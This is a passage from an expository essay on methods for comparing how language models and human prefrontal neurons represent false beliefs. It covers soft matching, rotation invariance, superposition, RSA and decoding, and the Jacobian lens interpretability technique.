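$$s(X,Y) = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, x_i^\top y_j.$$

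Here $x_i$ lists the responses of unit $i$ in one system to every stimulus, and $y_j$ lists those of unit $j$ in the other. Both lists are standardized, so their dot product is a correlation. $P_{ij}$ is the weight on the pair of units $i$ and $j$, and all units within a system have the same total weight. If the systems have equally many units, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. With 212 cells and 8,192 dimensions, each cell would divide its weight among about 39 dimensions.

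The false-belief and apples model scores 1 when matched with itself but only 0.71 when matched with its rotated version, although the two contain the same information.

Searching for the best pairing always finds some correlation by luck, so a positive score alone does not show that the axes matter. Khosla and Williams therefore rotated one system's axes gradually and recomputed the score. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation should not change the score on average. In their image-recognition networks, the score fell steadily in both early and late layers, across different starting weights, architectures and training images. Khosla and Williams suggest that nonlinearities such as the ReLU favour certain axes.

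Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended this work to several types of brain data in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found axes that were consistent across individuals, across artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. The shared axes also required fewer active neurons and less wiring, which supports the argument from energy use. This is good evidence that brains have privileged axes, but the artificial networks were convolutional and trained on natural sensory stimuli, so the evidence does not extend to language models or to beliefs.

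Shared axes may also help a network perform. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers while pushing their axes towards or away from those of a reference network. Pushing towards the reference gave higher accuracy in every layer tested. However, the soft-matching score used to do this also falls when two networks represent different information, so pushing it down could have damaged the information a network represents as well as changing its axes.

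### Why hard tasks may force units to match

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for shared axes. Suppose two networks contain the same information up to a linear map, both before a layer's nonlinearity and at the next layer. With a ReLU, each unit's output bends where its weighted sum crosses zero. If one network's units were mixtures of the other's, the bends would fall in different places, and no linear map could line them up afterwards. The units must therefore match one to one, apart from their scale, wherever the task uses the bend.

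The share of matched units is at least $m/d$, where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number that can solve the task. If a layer has 4,000 units and the task requires at least 3,000, at least 75% must match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that allows small errors. A further theorem shows that networks that agree at the last layer also agree at earlier ones, provided that they have no redundant units and their weights don't fall in certain exceptional settings.

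In transformers, a one-to-one match has been derived for MLP neurons and for attention heads, but not for the coordinates of the residual stream. As the rotation argument suggests, two residual streams can agree up to a linear map while their coordinates differ completely.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of comparison method matters little for hard tasks. Their theorem excludes residual-stream dimensions, so the conclusion doesn't apply to them. Applying it to human cells requires assuming that the brain and the model solve sufficiently similar tasks and that neither has redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi leave the question of redundancy in brains to future work.

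In an earlier study, Khosla and Williams compared four image networks with brain scans of people viewing 1,000 pictures. The networks performed about equally well at linear prediction of the scans, but under soft matching, convolutional networks matched the ventral visual stream, a pathway involved in recognizing objects, better than transformers did. A transformer's last-layer values are residual-stream coordinates, so the transformers' lower score could reflect arbitrary axes rather than a less brain-like representation. The comparison also used voxels, not single cells, as the brain's units.

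### Superposition can hide a match

Two systems can also match badly because their units combine the same features differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show how much this lowers the score in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. If each unit in one system represents a single feature and each unit in the other adds up $n$ independent features with equal weights, the correlation between matched units is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features.

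In one experiment, pairs of small networks learned to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Even when both networks in a pair stored the same features, they arranged them differently. Comparing SAE features instead of neurons raised the soft-matching score sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron networks had few features in common.

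In larger image networks, SAE features improved matching in the deeper layers but worsened it in an intermediate layer of one network. Using SAE features instead of the network's own units also improved linear prediction of brain scans, by 13.9% for a convolutional network and 3.5% for a transformer. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs might have built new representations instead of separating existing features. Their matching test for the transformer also used the outputs of MLP blocks, whose coordinates rotate with the residual stream, so rotation as well as superposition may have contributed to its low initial score.

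A low soft-matching score between a language model and the prefrontal cortex would therefore be hard to interpret. The two might represent beliefs differently, or they might represent them similarly but in different combinations or along rotated axes.

### Methods that ignore rotation

Other methods avoid this ambiguity by comparing what the units represent together. Three common ones give the same result when we rotate a system with an orthogonal matrix $R$.

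Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how far apart the responses to every pair of stimuli are, then checks whether the same pairs are close together in the other system. If $u$ and $v$ are the responses to two stories, rotation leaves their distance unchanged:

$$\lVert uR - vR\rVert = \lVert (u-v)R\rVert = \lVert u-v\rVert.$$

Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation $Q$ that brings one system's responses $Y$ closest to the other's, $X$. If we have already rotated $Y$, the search simply finds a different $Q$, and the smallest distance is the same:

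$$\min_Q \lVert X - (YR)Q\rVert = \min_Q \lVert X - YQ\rVert.$$

Ridge-penalized decoding predicts something, such as the type of story, from a weighted sum of all the units, with a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector $w$. Rotating the weights along with the data gives the same predictions and the same penalty:

$$(XR)(R^\top w) = Xw, \qquad \lVert R^\top w\rVert = \lVert w\rVert.$$

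Small changes to these methods can make their results depend on the axes. Many RSA studies use Pearson correlations, which first subtract each response's average over the units. The arrow (3, 4) averages 3.5, but along the turned axes it is (5, 0), which averages 2.5. Rescaling every unit to the same variance before decoding also makes the result depend on the axes. So does an L1 penalty, because rotating the weights (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) raises the sum of their absolute values from 1 to 1.41.

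A method can be invariant to rotation and still be sensitive to other irrelevant differences. In RSA, a single outlier dimension can dominate the distances. Yamins and Nayebi point out that duplicated units have a similar effect, since each copy stretches the distances along its axis. Electrodes that sample many cells of one type could distort RSA in the same way. Ridge-penalized decoding is less sensitive to duplicates because it can divide the weight among the copies.

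| Measure | Depends on the chosen axes? |
|---|---|
| Percentage of responsive units | Yes |
| Top 1% of units chosen by a localizer | Yes |
| Soft matching | Yes, by design |
| RSA with ordinary distances | No |
| Procrustes alignment | No |
| Ridge-penalized decoding from all units | No |

### What remains of the belief comparison

The 2023 study's percentages of responsive dimensions change when the coordinates are rotated. Averaging them over many random rotations would not solve the problem, because the average would still depend on the number of trials, as in the earlier calculation for a single belief direction. Researchers could report the size of the belief shift instead of counting units.

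The decoding result survives a change of coordinates, as long as the classifier uses a ridge penalty and nobody rescales the dimensions separately. Falcon-40B's 81% accuracy would be the same in any rotated copy of the model. But the human figure of 78% depends on the axes, because it comes from 49 cells that the researchers selected one at a time. This is legitimate for cells, but the two percentages therefore measure different things. Decoding from all 212 cells would be more comparable to decoding from all 8,192 dimensions.

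Even with identical methods, decoding the same information from two systems would not show that they share a code, because decoding works on any system that contains the information in a linearly readable form. For example, suppose system A has separate signals for false beliefs and outdated photographs, while system B has one signal for anything out of date and another for whether the story is about a photograph. A linear decoder could identify false-belief stories in both.

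| Story | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| False belief | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Accurate photograph | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Outdated photograph | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |

A classifier with a cut-off of 1 on the first coordinate separates true from false beliefs perfectly in both systems. Applied unchanged to the photograph stories, it scores 50% in system A and 100% in system B. In system A, going from a true to a false belief changes the vector by (2, 0), but going from an accurate to an outdated photograph changes it by (0, 2), at a right angle, so the classifier can't detect the second change. In system B, both changes are (2, 0). Rotation preserves the angle between the changes, so this difference between the codes doesn't depend on the axes.

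The human cells resemble system A, because a discriminant trained on beliefs performed at chance on photographs. Falcon-40B could resemble either system, because the 2023 study did not include photograph stories.

### Why overall similarity is not enough

If both systems were given the same stories, RSA could produce a high overall similarity score even though they represented beliefs in unrelated ways.

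One reason is that belief may account for very little of the variation between stories. In the earlier example where a single direction produced 516 responsive dimensions, the belief shift was about 8% of the stream's typical fluctuation, and its square was 0.6% of the total variance. Changing how such a model represents belief would hardly affect the distances between stories. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Representation biases* that networks can represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones, so a comparison of representations may mostly reflect the simple ones.

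A network's similarity score with the brain may depend on only a few dimensions. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from diverse image networks. When they reduced each network to fewer than ten of the dimensions it shared most with other networks, its similarity to the brain changed little. If language models behave similarly, their resemblance to the prefrontal cortex might rest on a few general properties of stories, such as length or topic.

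Two systems can have highly correlated geometries while relying on entirely different features, if those features occur together in the stimuli. For example, a brain that tracks a character's beliefs and a model that tracks surprising events could have similar geometries on stories in which false beliefs and surprises coincide.

*Beyond Object-Level Alignment (2026)* tests more specifically whether brains and image networks preserve the same change, such as the change from inanimate to animate objects. It reports the remaining mismatch for each property relative to a shuffled baseline. Across five people, this was 0.39 for animacy, between 0.52 and 0.72 for the five other main properties, and about 0.73 for properties such as whether one can hold or ride an object. Similarity varies widely between properties, so a good overall match would provide little evidence about belief in particular.

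### A stronger test for beliefs

For beliefs, the most informative comparison would be between the patterns of change across conditions in the model and in the brain. Researchers would give the model the stories from the human study, including those about photographs, the agent at the window and the listener's own beliefs. They would train a classifier on one contrast, such as other people's true versus false beliefs, and test it on the other contrasts without retraining.

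If a model matches the human results, a classifier trained on other people's beliefs should fail on photographs and on the listener's own beliefs. It should still succeed when the jar moves in both stories but Tom sees the move in only one. A model could easily differ, for example by using one general signal for anything out of date, in which case the classifier would also work on photographs. The comparison with "own beliefs" needs some caution because, for a language model, the term only means text that addresses the reader as "you".

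The test should also use new kinds of stories. In 2021, Jamali and colleagues decoded false beliefs about an object's identity with 81% accuracy and about its location with 84%. Training a classifier on beliefs about location and testing it on beliefs about identity would show whether each system has a common code for both. Changing the characters, objects and wording would make it harder for the classifier to succeed by using confounds in the original stories.

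Researchers could also compare the geometry by averaging each system's responses in each condition and measuring the distances and angles between the averages. Four conditions give only six distances and 24 ways to relabel the conditions in a permutation test, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.04. Adding the listener's own true and false beliefs as two more conditions would give 15 distances and 720 relabellings.

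Noise makes all distances look larger, so the researchers should compute each distance from two independent halves of the trials. They should also check how well one half of the cells agrees with the other, because this agreement limits how closely a model can be expected to match the noisy recordings. With about 12 cells per session, the limit could be low. A classifier's failure to transfer from beliefs to photographs would mean little if it also failed on new belief stories.

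A matching pattern would be better evidence of a shared code than a matching percentage of units, because many systems from which information can be decoded would not have matching patterns. A match still would not show that either system uses the code to answer questions.

### Directions defined by their effect on the output

In language models, researchers can also choose directions by their effect on the model's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) does this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the J-lens finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text.

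A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector affect another. With vectors written as columns, let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the final stream at the same or a later position. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

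If $W_U$ converts the final stream into token scores, each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one token. Averaging over texts matters because a direction might promote a word in one text for reasons specific to that text.

These directions rotate with the stream. If every stream vector $h$ becomes $Qh$, then $J_\ell$ becomes $QJ_\ell Q^\top$ and $W_U$ becomes $W_U Q^\top$, so the scores before normalization are unchanged:

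$$(W_U Q^\top)(QJ_\ell Q^\top)(Qh) = W_U J_\ell h.$$

Gurnee and colleagues tested the directions mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The "soccer" direction was strong just before the answer, and replacing it with the "rugby" direction changed the answer to rugby.

They also split the model's representation of each concept into a part made from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically contained 6% to 7% of the variance. After rescaling both parts to the same size, they used each to replace the item the model had chosen. The J-lens part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. A small part of a representation can therefore have most of the effect on the model's answers, and a method that selects units by their variance could easily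 miss that part.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache stress that the J-lens directions run through ordinary units that also carry other information, not through a dedicated population. They think the brain, by contrast, probably evolved dedicated cell types for sharing information widely, although they note possible signs of overlapping codes in some prefrontal recordings.

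In the same collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports replicating some of the findings in an open-weight model. Nanda considers the lens a useful approximation, better for suggesting hypotheses than confirming them. It is limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens, which excludes "false belief".

In a test on two small GPT-2 models, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens, an older method that applies $W_U$ to earlier layers without the Jacobian. It was worse at recovering the model's own next token in all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and in 22 of 23 in the larger one. Predicting the next token is not the J-lens's main purpose, but it was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which should have suited it. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, but researchers who want to use the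 J-lens on models as old as Falcon-40B should still check first that it works there.

Researchers studying belief could use the lens to choose a direction for each possible answer. In the story where Ned doesn't see the apple fall, the answers are "tree" and "ground". If swapping the two directions changed the model's answer about where Ned will look, the model would be using them to answer the question about his belief. Researchers should then try the same swap on a question about where the apple really is, because Steele and colleagues found that belief and reality share the subspace that stores the answer.

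The lens could still miss part of how a model handles beliefs. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens directions for Spanish and French, the model named the wrong language when asked but kept writing in Spanish. A model might similarly use Tom's belief to continue a story without representing it in a form it can report.

The lens has no equivalent for the human recordings, because researchers can't calculate how a small change in one cell's firing would alter a patient's answer. The lens can help researchers choose directions in a model, but comparing those directions with human cells still requires matched stories and tests of transfer between conditions.
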